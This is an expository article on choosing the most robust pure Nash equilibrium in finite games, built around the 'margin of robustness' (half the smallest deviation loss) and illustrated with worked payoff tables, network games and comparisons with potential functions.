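# Choosing the most robust Nash equilibrium in a finite game

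## What is the problem of choosing among several equilibria?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what other people choose. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Many games have several equilibria, sometimes with very different consequences for the players, and the definition does not distinguish among them. Equilibrium selection is the branch of game theory that studies reasons to expect or recommend one equilibrium over the others.

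One natural reason to choose one equilibrium over another is that it is more robust. An equilibrium that still holds after a large disturbance seems a safer choice than one that a small disturbance would break. But there are many ways to disturb a game, and an equilibrium that holds up well under one may do badly under another.

### Games, payoffs and best replies

A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every possible combination of actions. The players choose independently, without knowing the others' choices, but they need not choose at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart are still playing a simultaneous game if neither knows the other's plan when it decides.

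A payoff is a number that represents how much a player likes an outcome, for whatever reason. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so a payoff of 3 against 1 means only that the player prefers the first outcome. On a cardinal scale, the size of the difference matters too. We can tell from the order alone whether a player would gain by switching actions, but not how much the player would lose. Robustness depends on the size of that loss, so all payoffs here are cardinal.

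A small table can show a whole two-player game. One player, Row, picks a row and the other, Column, picks a column. Each cell lists Row's payoff first and Column's second. The game below is the running example, called the two-by-two example.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best reply is an action that yields a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Column plays Left, Row's best reply is Up, which yields 10, while Down yields 0. If Column plays Right, Row's best reply is Down, which yields 2, while Up yields 0. Column's best reply to Up is Left, and to Down is Right. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player is playing a best reply to the others. The cells (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are Nash equilibria. In the other two cells, each player could gain by switching alone. At (Up, Right), for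 instance, Row could gain 2 by switching to Down, and Column could gain 1 by switching to Left.

### Pure, mixed, strict and weak equilibria

Both of those equilibria are pure, meaning each player picks one action. Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. In that game, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

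The solution is to let players randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and a mixed equilibrium is one in which at least one player randomises. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show heads half the time. John Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every finite game has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed.

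The two-by-two example has a mixed equilibrium as well as its two pure ones, making three in all. Row will randomise only if Up and Down have the same expected payoff, which happens when Column plays Left with probability 1/6 (Up then yields 10 × 1/6 and Down yields 2 × 5/6, both 5/3). Column will randomise only if Row plays Up with probability 2/3, which gives Left and Right the same expected payoff of 2/3. According to Eric van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), almost every finite game has an odd number of equilibria, and a game with k pure equilibria almost always has at least k − 1 mixed ones.

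Mixed equilibria are hard to defend as robust. A player who randomises must be indifferent between the actions in the mix, since otherwise the player would do better by dropping the worse one. Any other mixture of the same actions would therefore do just as well, so the player gains nothing by keeping to the equilibrium probabilities. Van Damme remarks that the only reason to use them is to keep the other players in equilibrium, and it is hard to see why anyone would care about that. The economist John Harsanyi offered an interpretation that is easier to accept, in which the probabilities describe what the other players expect from someone whose exact preferences they do not know.

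An equilibrium is strict if every player who changes action alone loses something. A strict equilibrium must be pure, because a player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent among the actions being mixed. But a pure equilibrium can be weak, meaning that some player could switch alone without losing anything. In an example from Nash, two players each get 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But neither would lose by switching either, and Nash labelled it "an example of instability".

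Van Damme reports that a large game with randomly drawn payoffs has at least one pure equilibrium with probability about 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent. Some classes of games always have one, and the most important for what follows is the class of games with a potential function. This is a single function of the players' actions that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. For example, if two drivers each get 1 for keeping to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise, the function that equals 1 when they match and 0 when they do not is a potential.

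If a combination of strategies gives a potential function its highest value, no player can raise the function by switching alone, so no player can gain, and the combination is a pure equilibrium. There may be other pure equilibria at lower values. The two-by-two example has no potential function, as we can see by going around its four cells from (Up, Left). Row switches to Down and loses 10, Column switches to Right and gains 2, Row switches back to Up and loses 2, and Column switches back to Left and gains 1. These changes add up to −9, but changes in a single function would add up to zero on returning to the starting cell.

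### Deviation losses

The gap between a strict and a weak equilibrium is a matter of whether a player would lose by leaving. The natural next step is to ask how much. A player's deviation loss at a pure equilibrium is what that player loses by switching alone from the equilibrium action to the best alternative. In symbols, if x is the equilibrium and uᵢ is player i's payoff function, the loss is

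uᵢ(x) − max uᵢ(y),

where y runs over all the combinations that differ from x only in player i's action. If the same expression comes out negative for anybody, x was not an equilibrium to begin with. If it is zero for somebody, the equilibrium is weak, and if it is positive for everybody, the equilibrium is strict.

With only two actions each, there is one alternative to check per player:

| Equilibrium | Row's deviation loss | Column's deviation loss |
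|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 10 | 1 |
| (Down, Right) | 2 | 2 |

Here the losses equal the payoffs because every failure to match gives 0, but in general they differ. Van Damme discusses a game in which two players each choose between a risky and a safe action. Each gets 4 if both take the risk and 2 if both play safe. If they choose differently, the one who played safe gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both matching combinations are strict equilibria. The risky one gives each player twice as much, but a player who deviates from it alone loses only 1 (4 against 3), while a player who deviates alone from the safe one loses 2 (2 against 0).

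Which equilibrium is more robust depends on how one combines the players' losses from deviating. At (Up, Left), Row would lose 10 and Column only 1, so Row has a strong reason to stay and Column a weak one. At (Down, Right), each would lose 2, which gives both a moderate reason to stay. Two criteria in this literature, the margin of robustness and risk dominance, combine the losses differently and disagree about this game. Comparing Row's 2 with Column's 1 also assumes that both players' payoffs are in the same unit, which utility theory alone does not guarantee.

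### Why Nash equilibrium gives no answer

The simplest proposal is to pick the equilibrium that everybody likes best. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. In the two-by-two example, both pure equilibria payoff-dominate the mixed one, which gives Row only 5/3 and Column only 2/3. Neither pure equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, because Row prefers (Up, Left), with 10 against 2, and Column prefers (Down, Right), with 2 against 1. The size of Row's preference makes no difference, since payoff dominance requires unanimity.

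Even when all the players prefer the same equilibrium, the choice may not be settled. In the game with the risky and the safe action, both players would rather have 4 than 2, but a player who doubts that the other will take the risk has a good reason not to take it either. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who proposed a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, concluded that rational players should choose the equilibrium with the higher payoffs in such a case. Van Damme did not find their arguments fully convincing.

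The classic argument for equilibrium, which van Damme reconstructs from Nash, does not show which equilibrium to choose. Suppose a correct theory of rational play recommends one action to each player, and everyone knows the theory. The recommendation must then be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player who believed it would do better by ignoring it. This argument is sound, but it assumes that the theory has already selected one of the equilibria. If Row and Column know only that (Up, Left) and (Down, Right) are the pure equilibria, neither can tell which action to take.

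Players can do badly when they don't know which equilibrium the others are aiming at. If Row aims at (Up, Left) and plays Up while Column aims at (Down, Right) and plays Right, the outcome is (Up, Right) and both get 0, less than they would get at either pure equilibrium. Nash called a game solvable only if players who take their strategies from different equilibria still end up at an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are solvable in this sense. All their equilibria also give the players the same expected payoffs, so it hardly matters which one they play. Nash had already observed in a one-page note, *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), that equilibria need not give the same expected payoffs in general.

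One of the games that Nash listed as unsolvable in 1951 is much like the two-by-two example. It has two pure equilibria, the first with payoffs of 1 and 2 and the second with payoffs of 2 and 1, so payoff dominance does not rank them. Nash added that "empirical tests show a tendency" towards the first. The deviation losses are 5 and 6 at the first equilibrium and 3 and 2 at the second. A single unexplained remark is weak evidence about behaviour, but it fits the idea that people tend towards the equilibrium with the larger deviation losses.

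### What might disturb an equilibrium

Sturdiness needs a disturbance to be sturdy against, and theorists have studied several kinds.

Whoever wrote down the game may have misjudged what the players want, or the payoffs may change later. If Column's payoff at (Up, Left) fell by a little more than 1 and nothing else changed, Column would switch to Right, so (Up, Left) would no longer be an equilibrium.

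Players may make mistakes. Row may intend Up but occasionally play Down by accident, and Column has to allow for that. Even a tiny chance of a mistake can give players a reason to leave an equilibrium, as Nash's weak equilibrium shows. When both players are certain to choose the second action, neither gains by switching. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose the first action by mistake, the first action has a small positive expected payoff and the second has a payoff of zero, so the second is no longer a best response.

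A subtler problem is doubt about what the other player knows. Row may know the payoffs almost exactly but still wonder whether Column knows them, or whether Column believes that Row does. Van Damme describes a model in which each player sees the payoffs of the risky-or-safe game with a slight error. Each can be nearly certain that taking the risk together would be best for both, yet still play safe, because each worries about what the other concluded from slightly different observations, about what the other thinks they concluded, and so on.

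Finally, a large population may play the game repeatedly. People adjust to what they have seen others do, and occasionally make a mistake or try something new. Most mistakes die out, but if enough happen together by chance, they can move the whole population from one equilibrium to another. Over a long enough period, the population may spend nearly all its time at the equilibrium that is hardest to disrupt.

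Each of these disturbances has led to its own criterion, and the criteria also differ in the kind of answer they give. Some are tests that an equilibrium passes or fails. Such a test can be too lenient to decide between equilibria. A refinement is an extra condition meant to rule out implausible equilibria, and Van Damme observes that strict equilibria had passed every refinement proposed up to the time of the survey. Both pure equilibria of the two-by-two example are strict, so none of those refinements separates them. Pass-or-fail tests built on players' doubts about each other are stricter and reject some strict equilibria.

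The alternative is to measure how robust each equilibrium is. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games*, objected that game theorists usually treat robustness as something an equilibrium either has or lacks. They borrowed an idea from control engineering, where designers ask how large an error a system can bear before it stops working, and scored each pure equilibrium by the size of the smallest change in payoffs that would stop it from being an equilibrium. Two strict equilibria can then have different scores, so we can ask which pure equilibrium of a game scores highest. They answered that question for a few standard games on networks and left the general case open.

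## How large a payoff error can a pure equilibrium survive?

Arditti and colleagues define a pure equilibrium's margin of robustness, or margin for short, as the size of the smallest payoff change that breaks it. They allow an error in every payoff of every player, up or down, and measure the size of a change by its largest single error. An equilibrium with the largest margin in its game is maximally robust.

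### Half the smallest deviation loss

Nobody has to search through all the possible errors to find a margin. It is half the smallest deviation loss of any player:

margin of x = ½ · minᵢ (player i's deviation loss at x).

To see why, let L be the smallest deviation loss, and suppose that no payoff changes by more than L/2. A player who considers deviating compares the equilibrium payoff with the payoff from the alternative. At worst the first falls by L/2 and the second rises by L/2, which narrows the gap by L. The gap was at least L, so the alternative is at best equally good. This holds for every player and every alternative, so the equilibrium survives.

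Slightly larger errors can break it. Take the player whose deviation loss is L. Lower that player's equilibrium payoff by a little more than L/2, raise the payoff from the best alternative by the same amount, and leave everything else alone. The player now gains by switching. Two wrong numbers in one player's payoffs are therefore enough, and the margin cannot be larger than L/2. (At exactly L/2 the worst case is a tie, which still counts as an equilibrium, so strictly speaking the margin is the limit of the sizes that break it.)

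In the two-by-two example, the deviation losses at (Up, Left) are 10 for Row and 1 for Column, so the margin is 0.5. Cutting Column's payoff there from 1 to 0.49 and raising Column's payoff at (Up, Right) from 0 to 0.51 breaks this equilibrium. At (Down, Right) both losses are 2 and the margin is 1, so (Down, Right) is maximally robust. Both equilibria are guaranteed to survive if the payoffs in the table may be off by 0.4, but only (Down, Right) is if they may be off by 0.8.

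An equilibrium fails if even one player would gain by switching strategies, so the margin depends on the player who would lose least by doing so. Row's loss of 10 therefore does not affect the margin.

Arditti and colleagues omit the factor of one half in an example. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets a if both defect, and a player who cooperates while the other defects gets d. They give the margin of mutual defection as a − d, but their own formula makes it (a − d)/2. With a = 1 and d = 0, errors of 0.6 can already break the equilibrium, because if 1 becomes 0.4 and 0 becomes 0.6, the player would rather cooperate.

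The idea of such a score is older than the 2020 paper. Emelichev and Bukhtoyarov (2003), in *On stability of Nash equilibrium situations and Pareto optimal situations*, calculated a "stability radius" for games in which actions are numbers and each payoff is a weighted sum of everybody's actions. In such a game a player's best action never depends on what the others do, so a strict equilibrium is the only equilibrium, and their formula can't help choose among equilibria. They also put the errors in the weights rather than in the payoffs, which changes the numbers. Mutual defection in their prisoner's dilemma has a stability radius of 1, but the deviation losses are 2 and 1, so its margin is 0.5.

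Liu, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, applied the margin to driverless cars, which have to guess what other drivers want. In their example, a fast car comes up behind a slow one, and in each of the two pure equilibria one of these cars changes lanes. To make the game easier to solve, they replaced its costs with nearby ones that give it a potential function. No cost changed by more than 0.125, and both equilibria of the new game had a margin of 0.5, so both had to be equilibria of the original game too.

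### What is left after an error

If the smallest deviation loss is L, a payoff error of size e, below the margin, leaves at least L − 2e of it. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) applies this to games between large populations. If the error is less than a quarter of the smallest loss, more than half of that loss remains, and the equilibrium action is still the unique best reply even when the populations' behaviour shifts slightly.

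*Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole payoff table for a class of two-player games. If a player who switches actions alone always gains or loses at least γ, wherever in the table the switch starts, then errors below γ/2 cannot reverse any player's preference between two actions. The game therefore keeps exactly the same pure equilibria. In the two-by-two example the smallest such gap is 1, so errors below 0.5 neither destroy nor create a pure equilibrium.

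An error larger than the margin can give a player a reason to switch, but the margin doesn't measure how much the player would gain, and the gain may be small. *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (2010) relies on the fact that if the payoffs in a table are off by at most e, no player at an equilibrium of that table could gain more than 2e in the true game by switching. For a pure equilibrium with smallest loss L, the bound tightens to 2e − L. Errors of 0.6 can break (Up, Left), for example, but Column then gains at most 0.2 by switching.

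### Other ways to measure an error

We can measure the size of a change by something other than its largest single error. Mathematicians call a rule for measuring size a norm, and Arditti and colleagues listed other norms as a direction for further work. If the norm treats every payoff in the table alike, the answer takes a few lines to work out.

An equilibrium breaks when the fall in some player's equilibrium payoff and the rise in the payoff from an alternative strategy add up to more than the player's original loss from switching. No other payoff has to change. The smallest change that breaks the equilibrium uses the player and alternative with the smallest loss, L, and the fall s and rise t that minimize the size of the change subject to s + t = L (or slightly more).

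- If size means the largest error, the best choice is s = t = L/2, and the margin is L/2.
- If size means the sum of all the errors, every split costs the same, and the margin is the full L.
- If size means Euclidean length, √(s² + t²), an equal split is again best, and the margin is L/√2.

All three belong to a family in which one raises the errors to a power p, adds them and takes the p-th root. The margin is then L · 2^(1/p − 1), which is L for p = 1, L/√2 for p = 2, and approaches L/2 as p grows without limit.

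| Equilibrium | Largest error | Euclidean length | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Up, Left) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (Down, Right) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |

Each of these margins is a fixed multiple of L, so in every finite game they all rank the pure equilibria the same way. In *Finite cooperative games*, Emelichev and Karelkina (2009) had already found a formula for the whole family of norms, but for errors in the parameters of the payoff functions. In *Finite Games with Perturbed Payoffs*, Emelichev and Nikulin (2020) allowed two different norms at once, for linear payoffs.

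It matters more whether we consider the worst error or a typical one. Suppose that every payoff in the two-by-two example has an independent, normally distributed error. With a standard deviation of 1, (Down, Right) remains an equilibrium with probability 85 per cent and (Up, Left) with probability 76 per cent, the same order as their margins. With a standard deviation of 2, the probabilities are 58 and 64 per cent, so (Up, Left) is now more likely to survive. Errors that large can plausibly give either player a reason to leave (Down, Right), but only Column a reason to leave (Up, Left), because Row would lose 10 by leaving. That loss affects the probability of survival but not the margin.

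### Coordination on a network

Arditti and colleagues worked out the most robust equilibria of some games on networks. In a network coordination game, each player chooses −1 or +1, gains 1 for every neighbour who makes the same choice and loses 1 for every neighbour who doesn't. A player's degree is their number of neighbours.

A player who switches turns every match into a mismatch and vice versa. With m matches and n mismatches, the player's payoff goes from m − n to n − m, so the deviation loss is 2(m − n), which is at most twice the player's degree. When everyone makes the same choice, there are no mismatches, so every player's loss reaches this maximum. Therefore, no other equilibrium is more robust than consensus, whose margin is the smallest degree in the network.

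In a network of two fully connected groups of three players, joined by a single link, the smallest degree is 2, so consensus has a margin of 2. It is also an equilibrium for one group to choose −1 and the other +1, but then each of the two players on the joining link has two matches and one mismatch. Each loses only 2 by deviating, so the split has a margin of 1.

Sometimes all the pure equilibria have the same margin. In another of the paper's games, each player chooses whether to pay c, where 0 < c < 1, for something that the neighbours can also use. In equilibrium, a player who pays would lose 1 − c by stopping, and one who does not would lose c by starting. Unless the network has no links, every pure equilibrium contains players of both kinds, so its margin is half the smaller of c and 1 − c.

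### When outsiders join the game

Payoffs may also change when new players join a group, because their actions add to or subtract from the existing members' payoffs. For each member, this change is a payoff error, and we can compare its size with the member's deviation loss.

To do this, Arditti and colleagues first average each member's payoffs over all combinations of the outsiders' actions, which gives a game among the members alone. Then they find the largest difference that the outsiders can create between each member's payoff and its average. If an equilibrium of the averaged game gives every member a deviation loss of at least twice that member's difference, no member has a reason to switch, whatever the outsiders do. The proof is the one above, applied to each player separately, so a member with a large deviation loss can tolerate a large disturbance even if another member cannot.

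They apply the result to networks that mix coordinating players with anti-coordinating ones, who gain from every neighbour who chooses differently. Such a network may have no pure equilibrium, as with one player of each kind, where the game is matching pennies. Let the coordinating players be the group and the others be outsiders. The averaged game gives equal weight to each outsider's choices of −1 and +1, so the outsiders' effects cancel. If all members of the group choose the same action, a member who deviates loses twice the number of their links to other members in that game. The outsiders can change the member's payoff by at most the number of the member's links to outsiders. The condition is therefore that every member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Such a group is called cohesive.

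A cohesive group can stay in consensus whatever the outsiders choose. For instance, four players who are all neighbours of each other can do so as long as none of them has more than three links to outsiders. With the group's choices fixed, the outsiders play a game that has a potential function, so that game has a pure equilibrium. Combined with the group's choices, it forms a pure equilibrium of the whole game.

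The more general condition stated in the paper is too weak. For this game, it would require only that a member's deviation loss be at least the number of outside links. A member with one link inside the group and two outside has a loss of 2 and would satisfy the condition, but would leave the consensus if both outsiders chose the other action. The result for cohesive groups does not depend on this condition.

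*Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games* (Arditti, Como and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to links of different strengths and to players who prefer one of the two actions. If a coordinating player wants to choose an action once a share r of the neighbours, weighted by link strength, have chosen it, the condition is that each member of the group has at least a share r of that weight inside the group. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since one of the paper's six-player networks has a pure equilibrium although its coordinating players are not a cohesive group.

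### The margin against the potential function

In a network coordination game, the number of matched links minus the number of mismatched links is a potential function, and consensus maximises it. Maximising the potential and maximising the margin select the same equilibria in this game, but not in general. This matters because there is a strong case for choosing the equilibrium that maximises the potential under another kind of disturbance, where players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

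Arditti and colleagues show this with a game in which seven players each want to differ from their neighbours. The potential is now the number of links between players who choose differently minus the number between players who choose the same. In equilibrium A, players 1, 4 and 6 choose +1 and the rest choose −1. In equilibrium B, players 1, 2, 6 and 7 choose +1 and the rest choose −1.

| Player | Neighbours | Deviation loss at A | Deviation loss at B |
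|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 4, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 4, 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |

The paper prints each of these losses at half its correct value, but its margins are correct. Equilibrium A separates the players on eight of the ten links, so its potential is 8 − 2 = 6, the highest possible. But player 1 has one neighbour on each side and loses nothing by switching, so the margin is 0. Equilibrium B separates the players on only seven links, so its potential is 7 − 3 = 4. Every player would lose at least 2 by switching, so the margin is 1. No equilibrium of this game can have a larger margin, because player 2 has only one neighbour and can never lose more than 2 by switching.

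The potential adds up what happens on all the links, so one indifferent player hardly affects it. The margin depends on that player alone.

The disagreement can be much wider, even with only two players. In the next game, the three-by-three example, both players always get the same payoff, so each cell needs only one number. The first player chooses the row and the second chooses the column.

| | a | b | c |
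|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| **b** | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure equilibria are (a, a) and (b, b). The shared payoff is a potential function, and (a, a) maximises it. At (a, a), the first player would lose 10 by switching, but the second would lose only 0.5 by switching to c, so the margin is 0.25. At (b, b), each player would lose 8 by switching, so the margin is 4. The maximally robust equilibrium is therefore (b, b), with sixteen times the margin of (a, a), although both players would prefer (a, a).

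This may not be good advice. If small errors lead the second player to choose c instead of a, the first player's best reply is still a, and they end up at (a, c), where each gets about 9.5, more than the 8 they would get at (b, b). Under the margin, this small change counts as a failure of the equilibrium, just as if the players had ended up with nothing.

The margin of (a, a) is low only because of action c, which gives the second player nearly the same payoff as a when the first player chooses a. Without c, the margin of (a, a) would be 5 and that of (b, b) would still be 4, so (a, a) would be chosen instead. Adding an action can never raise the margin of an existing equilibrium, and adding one that does almost as well as the equilibrium action brings the margin close to zero. Whoever writes down the game can therefore influence which equilibrium is chosen by how finely they divide up the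 actions.

Liu and colleagues noticed the same effect in driving. Equilibria tend to have larger margins when a car chooses among accelerations of −3, −1, 1 and 3 metres per second squared than when it can choose every whole number from −3 to 3. They concluded that game theory may be more reliable for predicting whether another driver will yield than how hard the driver will brake.

If the actions form a continuum, the margin disappears because there are alternatives arbitrarily close to the equilibrium action. In *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) proved that an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can upset any equilibrium. They measure changes in the slopes of the payoff functions instead, and note that finite games do not have this problem.

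### Why two-by-two games are different

With two players, two actions each and an exact potential function, the margin and the potential always rank the pure equilibria in the same way. Call the potential φ, and suppose that the equilibria are (A, A) and (B, B). A player who leaves either of them alone ends up at (A, B) or (B, A). Let M be the larger of φ(A, B) and φ(B, A). Since a change in a player's payoff equals the change in the potential, the smallest deviation loss is φ(A, A) − M at the first equilibrium and φ(B, B) − M at the second. Halving these and subtracting gives

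margin of (A, A) − margin of (B, B) = ½ [φ(A, A) − φ(B, B)].

So the equilibrium with the higher potential has the larger margin. If two pure equilibria instead lie in the same row or column, one player can move between them without gain or loss, so both have the same potential and a margin of zero.

For example, the game with the risky and the safe action has a potential function that equals 1 when both players take the risk, 2 when both play safe, and 0 otherwise. The margins are 0.5 for the risky equilibrium and 1 for the safe one, and their difference is half the difference in potential, as expected. The safe equilibrium is best by both criteria.

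The proof works because the two equilibria have the same neighbouring cells, so the same M appears in both losses. It does not apply to the three-by-three example, where (a, a) has a neighbour worth 9.5 and (b, b) has none worth more than 0. It does not apply to the two-by-two example either, because that game has no exact potential.

### The trouble with units

The main objection to the margin is that it depends on the scale of the payoffs. If we divide all of one player's payoffs by ten, that player still prefers the same outcomes and gambles, so the best replies and equilibria stay the same. But the margins and their order can change.

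Dividing Row's payoffs in the two-by-two example by ten changes the maximally robust equilibrium from (Down, Right) to (Up, Left), although the players' preferences stay the same. At (Up, Left), the deviation losses become 1 for Row and 1 for Column, and the margin is still 0.5. At (Down, Right), they become 0.2 for Row and 2 for Column, and the margin drops from 1 to 0.1. Any divisor above two also makes (Up, Left) the maximally robust equilibrium.

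Rescaling a player's payoffs can change the ranking unless one equilibrium has the larger deviation loss for every player. In the risky-or-safe game, both players lose more by deviating from the safe equilibrium, so it has the larger margin on any scale. In the two-by-two example, Row loses more by deviating from one equilibrium and Column loses more by deviating from the other, so the ranking depends on the scale.

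One reply is to put the players on a common scale by dividing each player's payoffs by the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. The result no longer depends on the original units. This range is 10 for Row and 2 for Column, so the losses become 1 and 0.5 at (Up, Left), and 0.2 and 1 at (Down, Right).

| Scale | Margin of (Up, Left) | Margin of (Down, Right) |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 0.5 | 1 |
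| Row's payoffs divided by 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Each player's payoffs divided by their range | 0.25 | 0.1 |

This also changes the choice to (Up, Left), but it is arbitrary in a new way, because the range depends on outcomes that may have little to do with either equilibrium. Suppose Column's payoff at (Down, Left) were −4 instead of 0. The original margins would stay at 0.5 and 1, but Column's range would grow to 6. The rescaled margins would then be about 0.08 and 0.1, and the choice would go back to (Down, Right).

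The margin makes most sense when the payoff units already have a meaning of their own. If the players are firms and the payoffs are profits, an error of a million pounds is the same size whichever firm's profit it affects. In the driving example, the engineers set the costs themselves and gave every car a cost of 1 for changing lanes.

The units also cancel if we know how accurate each player's payoffs are, because we can then divide each player's payoffs by that player's largest plausible error. The margin becomes the largest multiple of these errors that the equilibrium can survive. If Row's payoffs in the two-by-two example are accurate to within 1 and Column's to within 0.1, (Up, Left) can survive errors up to five times that large, while (Down, Right) can only survive errors up to that size. If both players' payoffs are accurate to within 1, the margins don't change from the original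 ones, and (Down, Right) is the safer choice.

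## Does a maximally robust equilibrium always exist, and is it unique?

Every finite game with at least one pure equilibrium has a maximally robust one, because it has finitely many pure equilibria and at least one of them has the largest margin. By comparison, every finite game has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, but some have no equilibrium that is robust to incomplete information.

The list is empty in matching pennies and, according to van Damme, in about 37 per cent of large games with random payoffs. In these games, the margin cannot be used to choose an equilibrium.

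The largest margin can also be zero. Lehrer, Solan and Viossat (2018), in *Equilibrium payoffs in finite games*, use a two-by-two game in which each player's payoff depends only on the other player's action. Neither player gains or loses by switching, so all four cells are equilibria with a margin of zero. All four are maximally robust by definition, though an arbitrarily small error could stop any of them from being an equilibrium.

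They also construct games in which only one of the equilibria has a positive margin. Here is a small game of that kind:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 100, 100 | 0, 100 |
| **Down** | 100, 0 | 1, 1 |

At (Up, Left) both players get 100, but each would still get 100 after switching alone, so the margin is zero. At (Down, Right) each gets 1 and would get 0 after switching alone, so the margin is 0.5. (Down, Right) is therefore the maximally robust equilibrium, even though each player gets a hundredth of what they would get at (Up, Left).

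The warning is easier to defend here than in the three-by-three example, where a small error moved the players to a cell that was nearly as good. In this game, a small error can lose them almost all of their payoff. If Row's payoff at (Down, Left) is really 100.01, Down is better for Row whatever Column does. Column's best reply to Down is Right, so (Down, Right) is the only equilibrium left.

### Ties

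In the public good game of Arditti and colleagues, where providing the good costs a player c, all the pure equilibria have the same margin, even though their total costs can differ. For example, suppose one central player has five neighbours who have no other neighbours. In one pure equilibrium, the central player provides the good and the five neighbours use it, at a total cost of c. In the other, the five neighbours provide it and the central player uses it, at a total cost of 5c.

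Some ties come from symmetry. In the network coordination game, payoffs are the same when everyone chooses −1 as when everyone chooses +1, so no rule based on payoffs alone can separate these two equilibria.

Otherwise, exact ties are rare. Two strict equilibria cannot differ in just one player's action, because that player would lose by switching from either one to the other, which is impossible. The deviation losses that determine their margins therefore come from different entries in the payoff table. If all the payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the probability that two such losses are equal is zero, as is the probability of a weak pure equilibrium. So in almost every game with a pure equilibrium, the maximally robust one is unique.

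Near ties matter more in practice, because the margins are computed from payoffs that may be wrong. An error of size e can change a margin by e, so it can close a gap of 2e between two margins. In the two-by-two example, errors just above 0.25 can reverse the order of the two margins, 0.5 and 1. Both would still be equilibria under errors that small, but we could no longer be sure which was maximally robust.

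### Equilibria in which someone randomises

Arditti and colleagues define the margin only for pure equilibria. For mixed equilibria, the same definition always gives zero, because a player who randomises is indifferent between the actions in the mix. Adding any positive amount to all of that player's payoffs from one of these actions makes it strictly better than the others, so the original mixture is no longer a best reply.

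Extending the margin to mixed equilibria would therefore give every finite game a maximally robust equilibrium, but this would mean little, because the largest margin could be zero, as in matching pennies.

A similar result holds when the payoffs are correct but people's beliefs about a population's behaviour are wrong. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* tests whether an equilibrium remains a best reply when the true shares of the population taking each action differ slightly from the reported ones. One example is the Hawk–Dove game, in which animals compete for a prize worth V and a fight causes harm C, which is greater than V. In the game's only equilibrium, a share V/C of the animals fight. Not fighting is strictly better if the true share is slightly higher, and fighting is strictly better if it is slightly lower, so the equilibrium fails the test.

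The paper proves that this is typical of games in which each payoff is a constant plus a weighted sum of the shares. Except in special cases, such as exactly equal payoffs, only strict pure equilibria pass. These are also the pure equilibria with a positive margin, although the two tests can disagree in the special cases. For example, suppose that action 1 always pays 0 and action 2 pays minus the share of people who take it. When everyone takes action 1, both actions pay 0, so an arbitrarily small payoff error can break the equilibrium. An error in the shares cannot break it, because it can only raise action 2's share above zero, which makes action 2 pay less than action 1.

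### Asking only that an equilibrium stay nearby

It seems too strict to treat the equilibrium of matching pennies as having no robustness. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the player who wants the coins to match gets an extra 0.2 for showing heads. Showing heads half the time is no longer an equilibrium for both players, but there is a nearby equilibrium in which the player with the bonus still shows heads half the time and the opponent does so 45 per cent of the time.

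This suggests a weaker requirement. An equilibrium is essential if every game with sufficiently similar payoffs has an equilibrium close to it, though not necessarily the same one. Lotidis and colleagues credit the idea to Wu and Jiang, who published it in 1962. A strict equilibrium is always essential because small errors don't move it. The equilibrium of matching pennies is also essential.

Some games have no essential equilibrium. One example is the game where players have no influence on their own payoffs. A tiny bonus for Up and Left makes (Up, Left) the only equilibrium, a tiny bonus for Down and Right makes (Down, Right) the only one, and no equilibrium of the original game is close to both.

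Such games are exceptional, and the reason involves the index, a whole number assigned to each isolated equilibrium, which Pahl (2026) explains in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*. After a sufficiently small change that leaves the payoffs in no special relation to each other, the indices of the equilibria near the original one add up to its index. If that index is not zero, at least one equilibrium must remain nearby. In almost all finite games every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1, so every equilibrium is essential.

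In such games, the sign of a determinant gives the index of an equilibrium in which every player randomises. In the two-by-two example, let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Row's gain from choosing Up over Down is 12q − 2, and Column's gain from choosing Left over Right is 3p − 2. The slopes of these gains form the matrix with rows (0, 12) and (3, 0), whose determinant is −36, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1. In matching pennies, the slopes are 4 and −4, so the determinant is 16 and the index is +1.

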